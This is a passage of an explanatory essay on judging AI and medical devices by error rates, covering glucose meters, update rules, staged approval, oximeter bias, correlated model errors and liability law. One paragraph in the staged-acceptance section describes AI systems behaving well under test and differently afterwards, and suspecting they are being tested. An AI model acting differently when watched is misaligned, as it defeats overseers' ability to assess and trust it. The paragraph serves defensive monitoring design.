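| Gmate Smart | 61% | 79% | 72% | 70.6% | 83.4% |

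The ReliOn Ultima's results show why independence matters. If each reading were independent, a fall from 97% to 75% would almost never happen by chance. Something probably affected many readings at once, such as a poor batch of strips or conditions at one clinic. A manufacturer who tested only in the first two settings would have had no warning of the fall.

The 12 meters did not necessarily become less accurate after clearance. Klonoff told MobiHealthNews that they had not consistently met the standards for which the FDA cleared them. The published paper more carefully compares them with the accuracy that regulators currently require. At least one, the OneTouch Ultra2, was designed for the looser 2003 standard. Thirteen of the 18 meters had at least 95% of readings within the wider band, which is slightly looser than the 2003 standard.

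The evidence is strongest against the four meters that passed no study. Each had between 83% and 93% of its readings within even the wider band. One of the four, the TrueTrack, had only two studies because its manufacturer recalled the strips, and the researchers counted the missing study as a failure.

Even for these meters, the results can't distinguish a decline after clearance from an original test that was too favourable. Klonoff and colleagues suggest several causes of decline, including larger-scale production, differences between batches of strips and improper shipping. Most of these have no direct equivalent in software, since copies of a program are identical and shipping does not degrade them. As with the meters, though, users may combine software with something the test did not include, such as a different camera.

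In a statement reproduced in Kwon and Brown's *Are Blood Glucose Meters Accurate?*, LifeScan, which makes the two OneTouch meters, said that its own surveillance showed continued compliance with FDA requirements and that it was working to understand the results. Four LifeScan employees, Katz, Grady and colleagues (2018), give the company's figures for the Verio strips in *OneTouch Blood Glucose Monitoring Systems*. Of 73,600 readings taken between 2010 and 2016, 97.8% were within the ISO limits, and the share was at least 97% every year.

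At that rate, about seven of the society's 319 Verio readings should have been inaccurate, but 25 were. This may be because LifeScan took its samples from randomly selected production batches, according to *Seven-Year Surveillance of the Clinical Performance of a Blood Glucose Test Strip* (2017), whereas the society bought strips in shops. Both figures could be right if some strips deteriorate on the way to customers, or if the society bought a poor batch. Katz and colleagues also cite an independent evaluation in which three batches of Verio strips each had at least 99.5% of readings within the limits. With results from 92% to 99.5% for the same product, a buyer should be wary of relying on any one of them.

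Ascensia, whose Contour Next ranked first, welcomed the study. Abbott, another manufacturer, paid for it, but Kwon and Brown report that the society ran it independently. One of Abbott's meters passed and another, the ReliOn Ultima, failed.

FDA clearance is still some evidence of accuracy. *A Review of Blood Glucose Monitor Accuracy* (2018) covers 143 meters from 58 publications and finds that those with clearance had about twice the odds of meeting the ISO limits. Regulators also learn about problems from reports of harm. FDA's *Risks of Using TRUE METRIX Blood Glucose Monitoring Systems by Trividia Health* advises users to test another way, if possible, until corrected meters are available. By 16 January 2026, Trividia had reported 114 serious injuries and one death associated with the problem. Such reports are essential for finding dangerous faults, but nobody can calculate an error rate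 from them without knowing how many readings users took and how many errors went unnoticed.

### When the software changes

A developer may update a learned system every month, and a small change can have surprising effects. Ladkin recounts a story about Linux, which left part of its memory uncleared at start-up. A programmer noticed this and added code to set that memory to zero. But the random number generator had been using the contents of that memory as a starting value, so the generator and other functions that relied on it stopped working properly.

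The cautious policy is to retest every version. For a limit of 1%, the zero-failure rule requires 299 cases each time, or 3,588 a year for monthly updates. The policy would also block many good updates. A system with a true error rate of 0.1% passes each test 74% of the time, so its developer has only a 3% chance of passing all 12 tests in a year. When a good update fails, users keep the old version, which may be worse.

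Reusing the same test cases is cheaper, and the maker of IDx-DR, the system that detects diabetic eye disease, did this for its updated version. But a developer that does this repeatedly may choose versions that happen to suit those patients.

Manufacturers normally need a new FDA authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Since Congress changed the law in December 2022, they can instead ask FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Under FDA's guidance, the plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer may then release an update without a new authorisation if the update falls within the plan and meets its criteria.

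Suppose the maker of an eye-disease detector wants to retrain it on new photographs and make it work with a second camera. Its plan could allow both changes if each new version is tested on patients whose data the maker has not used before and the lower confidence bound on sensitivity is above 85%. The plan would not allow the maker to release a version that fell short. It also would not allow a version that diagnosed glaucoma as well, because that would be a new use.

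Updates are still retested under such a plan. FDA approves the test in advance, and the manufacturer runs it and judges the result. This is faster, but the company that decides whether an update passes also profits from releasing it. Fixed criteria limit its discretion, as long as each update is compared with a fixed level of accuracy and not with the previous version. If each update could have a sensitivity one percentage point lower than the last, ten updates could lower it from 87% to 77% without any of them failing.

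A comparison of error rates can also miss changes that matter to users. Suppose the old and new versions each make 20 errors in 1,000 cases, but only five are the same. The error rate is still 2%, yet the new version gets 15 cases wrong that the old one got right. A doctor who had learned where the old version was unreliable would now check the wrong cases. Testing both versions on the same cases would reveal this.

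A plan seems best suited to frequent changes of a similar kind, for which the manufacturer can obtain fresh test cases cheaply. Replacing the whole model under a plan is harder to justify, because FDA would have approved the change without knowing what kind of errors the new model makes.

### Accepting a system in stages

An authority can also introduce a system gradually and reduce supervision as evidence accumulates. Suppose a state allows an AI system to prescribe acne treatments from a short list of topical medicines, without the patient visiting a doctor. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400 patients, doctors review the decisions afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

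If the doctor finds no errors among the first 100 patients, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%.

After 500 patients without an error, the bound is 0.6%. These figures hold if each patient receives one prescription, the software version doesn't change, and doctors notice every mistake. If the doctors overlook one mistake in five, perhaps because they have already seen the system's recommendation, the bounds rise to about 3.7% and 0.75%.

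The change at the 100th patient matters most for safety, because from then on a mistake reaches the patient before a doctor sees it. At an error rate of 3%, which a first stage with no errors can't rule out, about 12 of the next 400 patients would receive a wrong prescription, which may be tolerable for acne creams but not for insulin.

Doctors can also infer little about unusual patients from the bounds. Suppose 2% of the patients are pregnant, which makes some acne treatments unsuitable. The first 500 would include about ten pregnant patients, and ten correct prescriptions would show only that the error rate for this group is below 26%. Doctors could approve each prescription for such patients themselves until they had seen enough of them.

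A larger weekly sample is likely to reveal a problem sooner. If doctors check 20 prescriptions a week and the error rate rises to 5%, they have a 64% chance of seeing an error in the first week and an 87% chance within two weeks. If the rate rises only to 1%, the chance is 18% a week, and the first error takes five or six weeks to appear on average.

An AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions in a Utah pilot. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that doctors would review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If they found no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be 1.2% after the first 250 patients and 0.24% after all 1,250. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, instead describes a review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class,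 followed by a random sample of about 10%.

With 250 renewals in each class, the 1.2% bound applies to each class separately, so good results for common drugs can't hide bad results for rare ones. On either account, Doctronic's system faces more review than the acne prescriber in the example, although it only continues treatment a clinician has already chosen. The best justification for the shorter trial would probably be the low risk of acne creams.

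Continued sampling also guards against deliberate changes in behaviour. A system, or an adversary with access to it, can behave well until testing ends and differently afterwards. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that no test that stops at certification can rule out such an adversary. Recent models' output sometimes includes suspicions that they are being tested, so their behaviour in a test may not match their behaviour in use. Reviewers can make it harder for a system to behave differently under review by sampling at random from decisions it has already made.

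## Whether an average error rate measures the harm

A weekly sample can show that a prescribing system errs in 1% of cases, but a slightly weak acne cream and a drug that endangers a pregnancy count equally in that figure. The harm a buyer should expect is

number of uses × error rate × average harm per error.

A buyer who compares two systems only by their error rates assumes that the last term is the same for both.

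An average error rate comes close to measuring the harm when errors are about equally damaging. One misread ballot position does about as much damage as another, so a voting-machine standard loses little by counting them alike. A single rate is also easy to understand, and a buyer can rank sellers by it. Sellers have little room to evade a measure the buyer fixes beforehand, but they have plenty if they can choose among measures. If two equally good systems compete on ten unrelated measures, each has a 99.9% chance of winning at least one, which its seller can then advertise.

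### When the condition is rare

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues take their main example from a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that never reports it could score about as well. The table assumes that 200 of 100,000 people have melanoma and compares that program with three imaginary apps on recall (the share of melanomas found) and precision (the share of alarms that are correct).

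| Program | Melanomas missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never reports melanoma | 200 | 0 | 99.8% | 0% | No alarms |
| App A | 80 | 120 | 99.8% | 60% | 50% |
| App B | 20 | 180 | 99.8% | 90% | 50% |
| App C | 10 | 1,990 | 98.0% | 95% | 9% |

The first three programs make 200 errors each, so accuracy can't distinguish a useless program from a fairly good one. App C has the lowest accuracy but finds the most cancers.

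The advertised figure may be the share of cleared patients who are free of cancer, rather than overall accuracy. The Associated Press headline that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite refers to accuracy "in ruling out cancer". In the general population, the program that never reports melanoma reaches 99.8% on that measure too. In a clinic where 5% of patients have melanoma, it would reach only 95%. An app that cleared 80% of the healthy patients there, and was right 99.8% of the time when it cleared someone, would find about 97% of the melanomas. A figure of 99.8% can therefore come from a worthless product or a very good one, depending on who was tested.

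Precision also changes with prevalence. If App C's recall and its false alarm rate among healthy people stayed the same, its precision would rise from 9% in the general population to about 71% in the clinic. A buyer should therefore ask for both rates and work out the precision for their own patients.

Measuring recall takes far more cases than measuring accuracy, because only people with the disease count towards recall. To show with 95% confidence that an app misses fewer than 10% of melanomas, a tester needs 29 melanomas, all of which the app must detect. At a prevalence of 0.2%, a random sample would need about 14,500 people to include that many.

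### When one kind of error is worse

Apps A and B have the same accuracy and precision, but A misses 60 more cancers and B sends 60 more healthy people for an unnecessary examination. The ICO's *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023) gives a similar example from recruitment. Letting an unqualified candidate through wastes some interview time, while rejecting a qualified one denies that person the chance of a job. The UK regulator advises organisations to decide which errors to avoid according to how severe they are.

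One way to do this is to choose a weight U, the number of false alarms that would do as much harm as one missed case. The loss is then

false alarms + U × missed cases.

| Program | Loss if U = 1 | Loss if U = 50 | Loss if U = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never reports melanoma | 200 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| App A | 200 | 4,120 | 40,120 |
| App B | 200 | 1,180 | 10,180 |
| App C | 2,000 | 2,490 | 6,990 |

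App B is better than App A if a missed melanoma counts for more than one false alarm. App C is the best of the three if a missed melanoma counts for more than 181 false alarms, because C finds ten more melanomas than B but raises 1,810 more false alarms.

Developers can also build the weight into the software. If the program estimates a probability p that a mole is malignant, referring the patient reduces the expected loss whenever p × U is greater than 1 − p, or

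p > 1/(1 + U).

If missing a case of a disease is 50 times as harmful as referring a healthy person, the program should refer anyone whose probability of having the disease is above about 2%. Ordinary accuracy counts the two errors equally, which raises the threshold to 50%, so a developer who aims for accuracy alone will produce a program that rarely reports a rare disease.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that such a weight assumes a patient's death can be traded against the efficiency of a health service, which some philosophers reject. But a developer who declines to choose a weight still has to choose a threshold, and every threshold implies a weight. Even a neutral-sounding measure such as balanced accuracy, often used for rare conditions, implies one. It averages recall and the share of healthy people correctly cleared, so if 200 of 100,000 people have melanoma, it treats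 one missed case as equal to 499 false alarms. That weight may be sensible, but it comes from the prevalence of the disease rather than a judgement of the harm.

A stronger objection is that every missed melanoma gets the same weight, although a thin one that a doctor finds next year is much less dangerous than a thick one. Assessors can use several weights, as error grids do for glucose readings, if they can agree on them. A buyer who can't settle on a weight can set separate limits for missed cases and false alarms, and calculate the loss for a range of weights to see whether the choice of product depends on the weight. Here App A never has the lowest loss, so the buyer can reject it without settling the ethical dispute.

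### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

Even a well-weighted average can hide which people the errors affect. A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through a finger to estimate the percentage of haemoglobin in the arteries that carries oxygen. Skin pigment absorbs some of the light, and a device that does not fully correct for this may read too high for people with darker skin.

Manufacturers test oximeters against blood samples from healthy volunteers who breathe air with reduced oxygen. They square the difference between each reading and the blood test result, average the squares and take the square root. The FDA's 2013 guidance recommended that this figure, known as ARMS, be no more than 3 percentage points for ordinary finger sensors. It also recommended testing at least ten volunteers, including at least two with dark skin, or 15% of the group if that was more.

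A device can meet that limit and still be much less accurate for one group. If s is the group's share of the readings, A₁ the ARMS for everyone else and A₂ the ARMS for the group, the overall figure A satisfies

A² = (1 − s)A₁² + sA₂².

If dark-skinned volunteers supply 15% of a pulse oximeter's test readings, its root-mean-square error (ARMS) can be almost 5 for them and 2.5 for the other volunteers, yet still be 3 overall. Squaring the errors also removes their direction, although a reading that is too high is more dangerous than one that is too low because it can hide a shortage of oxygen.

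In *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (2020), Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues looked for this in hospital records. They paired oximeter readings with blood tests taken within ten minutes. Among pairs where the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, a range that usually reassures doctors, they counted how often the blood test showed a true value below 88%, which is dangerously low.

| Hospitals | Black patients | White patients |
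|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan, 2020 | 88 of 749 readings (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 (3.6%) |
| 178 hospitals, 2014–2015 | 160 of 939 (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 (6.2%) |

Oximeters missed low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. The combined rate for Michigan, 5.3%, is close to the rate for White patients because they supplied nearly four-fifths of the readings. The study used recorded race, not measured skin colour. It included only patients ill enough to need arterial blood tests, so the rates may be lower in healthier people. But patients in both groups were ill, and the gap appeared in both sets of hospitals.

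Fawzy, Wu and colleagues (2022) found a smaller gap among COVID-19 patients at five hospitals in the Johns Hopkins system. Of those with paired measurements, 28.5% of Black patients had at least one hidden episode of low oxygen, against 17.2% of White patients. The measurement error probably affected care, because doctors used oxygen levels to decide who qualified for treatment, and the researchers estimated that doctors recognised eligibility later in Black patients.

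The FDA warned doctors and patients about the problem in 2021. In January 2025 it published draft guidance recommending that manufacturers test on at least 150 volunteers, up from ten, spread them across three bands of skin tone, and compare errors between the bands. Like the 2013 version, the draft is not binding.

Manufacturers have begun to market oximeters on their accuracy across skin tones. Pennic (2026), in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*, reports an ARMS of 1.6% across diverse skin tones. Medtronic also has clearance for a processor designed to give more consistent readings across skin tones. A low overall ARMS does limit how inaccurate a device can be for any large group, because the group's ARMS can't exceed the overall ARMS divided by the square root of the group's share of the readings. If people with dark skin supplied a quarter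 of the readings and the overall ARMS was 1.6%, their own ARMS could be at most 3.2%. A buyer would still learn more from the group's measured ARMS than from this upper limit.

### What it costs to test each group

A test with only two dark-skinned volunteers was unlikely to detect the problem. A study would need about 165 independent readings from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as Michigan's, and repeated readings from one finger are far from independent.

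The number of test cases grows quickly when a buyer wants a guarantee for every group. Three bands of skin tone, two sexes and three age ranges make 18 combinations. If each needs the usual 299 error-free cases for a 1% limit, the total is 5,382. That assumes the tester can recruit each group separately. If cases arrive at random and the smallest group makes up 2% of users, the tester needs about 15,000 cases to get 299 from that group.

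The buyer doesn't have to raise the confidence level to allow for the number of groups, because a system that exceeds the limit in any group has at most a 5% chance of passing that group's test, and therefore of passing them all. But a seller whose system has a true error rate of 0.1% in every group, a tenth of the limit, has only a 0.5% chance of getting through all 5,382 cases without an error.

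One compromise is to limit the error rate to 1% overall and 3% in each group, which requires 99 error-free cases per group instead of 299. Statisticians can also use results from similar groups to make the estimate for a small group more precise, but this works only if the groups are in fact similar. An oximeter study that relied heavily on results from light-skinned volunteers to estimate the error in dark-skinned volunteers would have hidden the difference it was meant to detect.

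### Errors that every user shares

Suppose 1,000 clinics use diagnostic software that breaks down on one day in 100. If each clinic has its own independent system, about ten clinics have to manage without it on any given day, and their neighbours can help. If all 1,000 use the same system and it always fails everywhere at once, every clinic is without it on the same one day in 100. The average failure rate is 1% in both cases.

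Shared errors can also concentrate on particular people. Suppose ten employers screen applicants with software that wrongly rejects 10% of the qualified ones, and everyone applies to all ten. The average qualified applicant receives one wrongful rejection, whether or not the employers use the same program. If they use ten programs that err independently, only one qualified applicant in 10 billion is rejected everywhere, but if they share a program that judges each person the same way every time, one in ten is. Losing one interview is a nuisance, while losing all ten may end a career, so the harm grows faster than the number of errors.

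Buying from different suppliers helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one public set of test results, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four options and the wrong ones are equally tempting, two wrong answers would match by chance a third of the time. Models from the same developer made more similar mistakes, but so did larger and more accurate models, even when different companies built them.

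Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so part of this overlap may reflect the questions, but it matters to users either way. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) examined 11 data sets of text, images and speech and found that every available model failed on the same people more often than would happen if the models' errors were independent. Improvements to individual models rarely reduced these universal failures. Both studies predate the current models, whose errors may overlap more or less.

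A buyer can run two systems on the same test cases to measure how often they make the same mistake, which their average error rates don't show. If each system is wrong on 2% of the cases and they make the same mistake on 1%, using the second to check the first will catch at most half of the first's errors.

### Which human, with what help

When nobody can say what error rate is tolerable, comparing the software with people seems a natural substitute. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied a striking comparison published in *Science* that October. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the company's system, MAI-DxO, simulates a panel of clinical experts who decide what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and revise their hypotheses as results arrive.

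EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%.

An earlier version of the study, from 2025, withheld the references and reported 85.5% for the system and 20% for 21 doctors. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that doctors normally have textbooks, colleagues and feedback, and that 21 generalists were too few to support broad conclusions. The newer figures partly support their objections. References closed 14 points of a 61-point gap, a substantial effect that still leaves most of the gap unexplained.

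Doctors might close more of the gap by consulting colleagues. The study compared the system with individual doctors, although a hospital would normally refer a patient with a baffling illness to a team of specialists. The right comparison depends on who would otherwise see the patient, so a remote clinic with one generalist could reasonably use the 36% figure, but a teaching hospital could not.

The choice of cases matters just as much. Doctors did better on the more typical cases and the system slightly worse, so its lead shrank from 47 points to 33. It might shrink further, or reverse, on the routine complaints that make up most of a doctor's work. Suppose doctors are right on 98% of routine cases and the system on 95%, while on hard cases doctors are right 47% of the time and the system 80%, as in the emergency set. If 5% of patients are hard cases, doctors are right 95.5% of the time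 overall and the system 94.3%. The system is more accurate overall only if more than about 8% of cases are hard. The routine figures are invented, and someone would have to measure the real ones before using the *Science* results to justify replacing doctors in general practice.

The score also depends on the task. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) covers another *Science* study from April 2026, in which an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on records of real emergency patients. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, praised the paper but noted that the emergency task was to offer a blinded second opinion, not to make decisions in real time. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for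 differential diagnosis* (2026) covers a third study from that month, which found that models were accurate on the final diagnosis but weaker at listing the possible diagnoses a doctor should consider along the way. Performance on that list matters more to a buyer who wants help at the start of a consultation.

All of Microsoft's cases were simulated, and the study did not measure whether patients would have recovered sooner. The scores also give every wrong diagnosis the same weight, so one can't tell whether the system's errors were more or less dangerous than the doctors'. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will interact with the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors. That study should answer some of these objections, but it won't show whether patients recover sooner unless the researchers also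 follow them.

### Whether matching people is enough

The argument for accepting a system that merely matches people is that rejecting it leaves the decisions to people, who make just as many errors, or to nobody. Suppose a system would cause 90 injuries a year where people cause 100. A regulator who waits four years for a version that causes only 50 allows 40 avoidable injuries in the meantime, and gains nothing if the better version would have arrived anyway. When the system is also cheaper or more widely available, even equal accuracy is an improvement, because it reaches patients no doctor would have seen.

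One argument for holding machines to a higher standard is that they make different mistakes, so they harm people who would have been safe with a human. Suppose a doctor and a program each miss five cancers in 100, and only one of these is missed by both. Replacing the doctor with the program saves four patients and harms four others. The four who are harmed have a real complaint, but the four who are saved would have had an equally good one if the doctor had stayed. The example better supports using both than holding the program to a higher standard. If either can flag a cancer, only one in 100 is missed, though there are more false alarms.

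A second reply is that the machine's error rate is less certain than the human one, because it usually comes from a test, while the human rate comes from long experience in real conditions. If the machine's rate could rise by half in use, its test rate would have to be 3.3% or lower to ensure that it does no worse than people who err 5% of the time. This uncertainty justifies a safety margin before acceptance, but the margin should shrink as records from actual use accumulate.

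The most persuasive reason to doubt that an average error rate measures the harm is that one model can replace thousands of people at once. Doctors trained in different places overlook different things, so one may notice what another missed. A hospital system that gives all their work to one model with the same average error rate loses that protection. Requiring a lower average would be a poor remedy, because a model that makes half as many errors could still make them all on the same day or in the same group of patients. It seems better to accept an average error rate equal to that of the people the model would actually replace, and to set separate limits on its error rate in each group and on how many users one fault can affect at once.

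## Whether an unavoidable error is a legal defect

A system that meets every limit its buyer set will still make errors, and some of the people it harms will sue. Under negligence law, the producer pays only if it took too little care, whereas under strict liability it pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful. In both Europe and the United States, the victim has to prove that the product was defective, even though lawyers often describe product liability there as strict. The producer's liability therefore depends largely on whether an error that nobody could reasonably have prevented counts as a defect.

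### How each rule affects care and use

Suppose a program makes a million decisions a year and errs on 0.1% of them, and each error costs somebody €500. Its 1,000 errors do €500,000 of harm a year. Halving the errors would cost the producer €600,000 a year and prevent €250,000 of harm.

Under the formula that the American judge Learned Hand gave in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a party is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Here the precaution costs €600,000 and prevents only €250,000 of harm, so omitting it is not negligent, and the victims bear the whole €500,000. Under strict liability the producer bears that loss instead, but still has no reason to spend €600,000 to save €250,000. The table also includes a case in which halving the errors is cheap.

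| Yearly cost of halving errors | Are they halved? | Producer's cost, negligence | Victims' loss, negligence | Producer's cost, strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €600,000 | No, under either rule | €0 | €500,000 | €500,000 |
| €200,000 | Yes, under either rule | €200,000 | €250,000 | €450,000 |

Both rules lead to the same level of care if courts can work out what the precaution would have cost. This is hard with a learned model, because a judge would have to estimate how much better the model might have been with more data or a different design.

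Negligence and strict liability lead to different levels of use, as the economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980. The program does 50 cents of harm per decision on average. Suppose a customer values a decision at 30 cents more than it costs to supply. Under negligence, the customer buys it because someone else bears the harm, and society loses 20 cents. Under strict liability, the producer adds about 50 cents to the price, and the customer stops buying. The difference is smaller when the customers are also the victims and know the risk, because they will take the 50 cents into account.

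Strict liability also gives producers a reason to look for better repairs, which matters a great deal for errors that are irreducible only because reducing them is currently too expensive. If an engineer found a way to halve the errors for €200,000, a producer under negligence law would have to adopt it and be €200,000 worse off. Under strict liability, the producer would save €50,000 a year.

The main economic argument against strict liability is that it can keep a safer system out of use. Suppose clerks make the same decisions with an error rate of 0.2%, which does €1 of harm per decision, and their employer pays only for careless mistakes. Replacing them with the program would halve the harm. But if few of the clerks' mistakes are careless, the switch would also add nearly 50 cents per decision to the employer's costs under strict liability, so the employer would not make it to save 40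 cents in wages. Applying strict liability to the clerks' mistakes as well would remove this distortion, but few legal systems do so.

### Infected blood

English courts have treated unavoidable harm in two different ways under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented a 1985 European directive. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect in all the circumstances.

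The earlier answer comes from *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001), in which the Queen's Bench Division ruled on the claims of 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. The blood authorities knew that some donations were infected, but no test could identify the infected bags when most of the claimants received their transfusions. The authorities argued that they had no choice but to supply hospitals, and that the public could expect reasonable precautions, not perfectly clean blood.

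Mr Justice Burton rejected this argument. The directive was meant to spare victims from proving fault, and a trial about whether the producer could have avoided the risk would restore much of that burden. He therefore held that avoidability was irrelevant, as were the cost and difficulty of precautions. The product's benefit to society was relevant only to whether the public, properly informed, had accepted the risk and should have done so.

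Burton also distinguished standard products, which perform as the producer intends, from non-standard ones, such as the infected bags, which are less safe than the producer's norm. For non-standard products, the main question could be whether the public accepted that a proportion would be faulty. The public had not accepted this for blood, because there had been no warnings or significant publicity, and what doctors knew did not count.

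The directive had a defence for producers who could not have discovered a defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Burton held that the defence no longer applied once the general risk was known, even if nobody could find the fault in a particular bag of blood. A developer who publishes an error rate would have difficulty relying on the defence for the same reason, because publishing the rate shows that the developer knew of the risk.

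Burton also considered what would follow if he was wrong and avoidability did matter. He found that the authorities could have taken further precautions, so the blood would still have been defective from 1 March 1988. The defect in individual donations would have been discoverable from 1 March 1990. Many of the claimants might therefore have won anyway, which makes the case a weaker test of his principle than it first appears.

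### Worn hips

In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a case about an artificial hip that had fractured, Mr Justice Hickinbottom took a more flexible approach. He reasoned that no medical product is completely safe, so a court may consider a product's benefits along with its risks, and how easily the producer could have made it safer. He saw little use in sorting products into standard and non-standard, and found the hip was not defective.

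The High Court's *Gee & Ors v Depuy International Ltd* (2018) dealt with 312 claimants and 341 artificial hips in which a metal ball moved against a metal lining. Such hips shed metal particles, and some patients react badly to the particles and need another operation. The claimants' main argument was that this tendency was itself the defect. Mrs Justice Andrews disagreed, because all artificial hips shed debris and none lasts forever. The claimants' fallback argument was that these hips failed more often than others, but she could not conclude that they were materially more likely to fail within ten years than a comparable product.

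The UK Supreme Court's *Hastings v Finsbury Orthopaedics Ltd and another* (2022) shows how much such a comparison depends on statistics. John Hastings had received another brand of metal hip in 2009 and needed a second operation in 2012. The parties agreed that the hip had to be no worse than the non-metal products surgeons would otherwise have used. Health service guidance set a benchmark that at most 10% of hips should be replaced within ten years.

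Records for Hastings's brand of hip gave an estimated replacement rate of 23.2%. But one surgeon had replaced ten of the 18 he implanted, and another surgeon had replaced 25 of 77. Without those two surgeons' patients, the estimate fell to 14.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.8% to 20.7%. A hip met the benchmark if its interval included 10%, so Hastings's brand met it by 0.2 percentage points.

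That rule is the reverse of the FDA's rule for continuous glucose monitors, which requires the whole interval to be on the safe side of the limit. Under the hip rule, a manufacturer benefits from having little data. With twice as many patients and the same estimate, the interval would have run from about 11% to 19%, and the hip would have failed.

The judges had better reasons than the interval for finding against Hastings. Surgeons had often chosen this brand for younger, more active patients, most of them men, whose hips tend to need replacing sooner. Alarming publicity had also made surgeons quicker to replace metal hips. The regulator's safety alert, which looked like powerful evidence of a defect, rested on the same unadjusted records. Hastings had not challenged the manufacturers' statistician, and he lost because he had not proved that the hip itself was worse.

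When data are scarce, the burden of proof can decide the case. A developer must show a certifier that the error rate is low, whereas a victim must show a court that it is too high. Suppose the limit is 2% and a program makes 25 errors in 1,000 test cases. The 95% interval for the true error rate runs from 1.6% to 3.7%, so neither side can prove its case to a scientist's usual standard. But a civil court requires only that a claim be more likely than not, and if all error rates seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that the true rate is above 2% is 89%. On those figures alone, the victim should win. Lord Tyre, the trial judge in *Hastings*, recognised this difference in standards when he rejected some of the statistician's objections.

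The parties in *Hastings* largely agreed on the law, so the UK Supreme Court did not have to choose between Burton's approach and the later one. But the court's summary of the principles cites *Wilkes* and *Gee*. The court also accepted that nobody can expect absolute safety from an artificial hip.

### A whole series of pacemakers

In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the EU Court of Justice considered heart devices that the manufacturer had recommended replacing because a component might fail. Nobody had examined the pacemakers removed from two patients, so neither could be shown to have the fault. The court held that if products in the same group or series have a potential defect, a judge may treat all of them as defective. Patients depend so heavily on a pacemaker that an abnormal risk of failure is enough to make it unsafe. The manufacturer could therefore be liable for the cost of the replacement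 operations.

The ruling fits software well, because if one copy of a version has an unacceptable tendency to err, every copy of that version does. But the ruling applies to an abnormal risk, so a claimant still has to show that the error rate is higher than people are entitled to expect.

### A diagnostic system with a 2% error rate

Suppose a program reads scans for 100,000 patients a year, and its developer publishes an error rate of 2%. The program misdiagnoses 2,000 patients, whereas doctors would have misdiagnosed 3,000.

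A lawyer who follows Burton could compare each diagnosis to a bag of blood. The developer intends every diagnosis to be right, so a wrong one falls below the developer's own standard, and nobody can tell in advance which ones are wrong. Statistical acceptance testing also treats outputs as separate items, some of which are faulty. On this view, the developer is liable for the harm from all 2,000 errors unless the public has accepted that some diagnoses will be wrong. Publishing the 2% error rate might show such acceptance if patients saw it, but probably not if it appeared in a manual that only hospitals read, since Burton disregarded what only doctors knew.

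A lawyer who follows *Gee* would reply that the hospital bought a program, not 100,000 diagnoses. The program does what its weights determine, and no copy departs from the design. The court should therefore compare the program's error rate with that of the alternative the hospital would have used. If the alternative was doctors with a 3% error rate, the program is not defective, and none of the 2,000 patients has a claim. If it was a rival program with a 1% error rate, all 2,000 might have a claim.

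Treating the program as a whole seems the better reading of European law. In *Krone* (2021), a reader sued a newspaper whose health column had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The EU Court of Justice held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A diagnosis is also information, but a court can still ask whether the software that produced it was safe. The comparison with blood remains useful for a copy that differs from the design, such as one corrupted by a failed installation.

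Judging the whole program makes causation hard to prove, however. Suppose a court finds that an error rate of 2% is acceptable and the program errs on 3% of patients. One in three of its errors is then excess, so a particular victim can show only a one-in-three chance that an acceptable program would have diagnosed them correctly. That chance exceeds one half only if the program's error rate is above 4%. A court could presume causation instead, but then a developer whose program made 2,000 errors in 100,000 patients would pay nothing, while one whose program made 2,100 would pay for them all.

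### The new European directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 directive for products first placed on the EU market or put into service there from 9 December 2026. It expressly makes software a product. According to the recitals, which precede and explain the articles, this includes AI systems and software that customers use over the internet (European Parliament and Council, *Directive on liability for defective products*, 2024). Free and open-source software is exempt if it is not part of any commercial activity. The old directive still applies to earlier products, but an old program could come under the new rules if it is substantially updated, because the recitals treat such an update as a new release.

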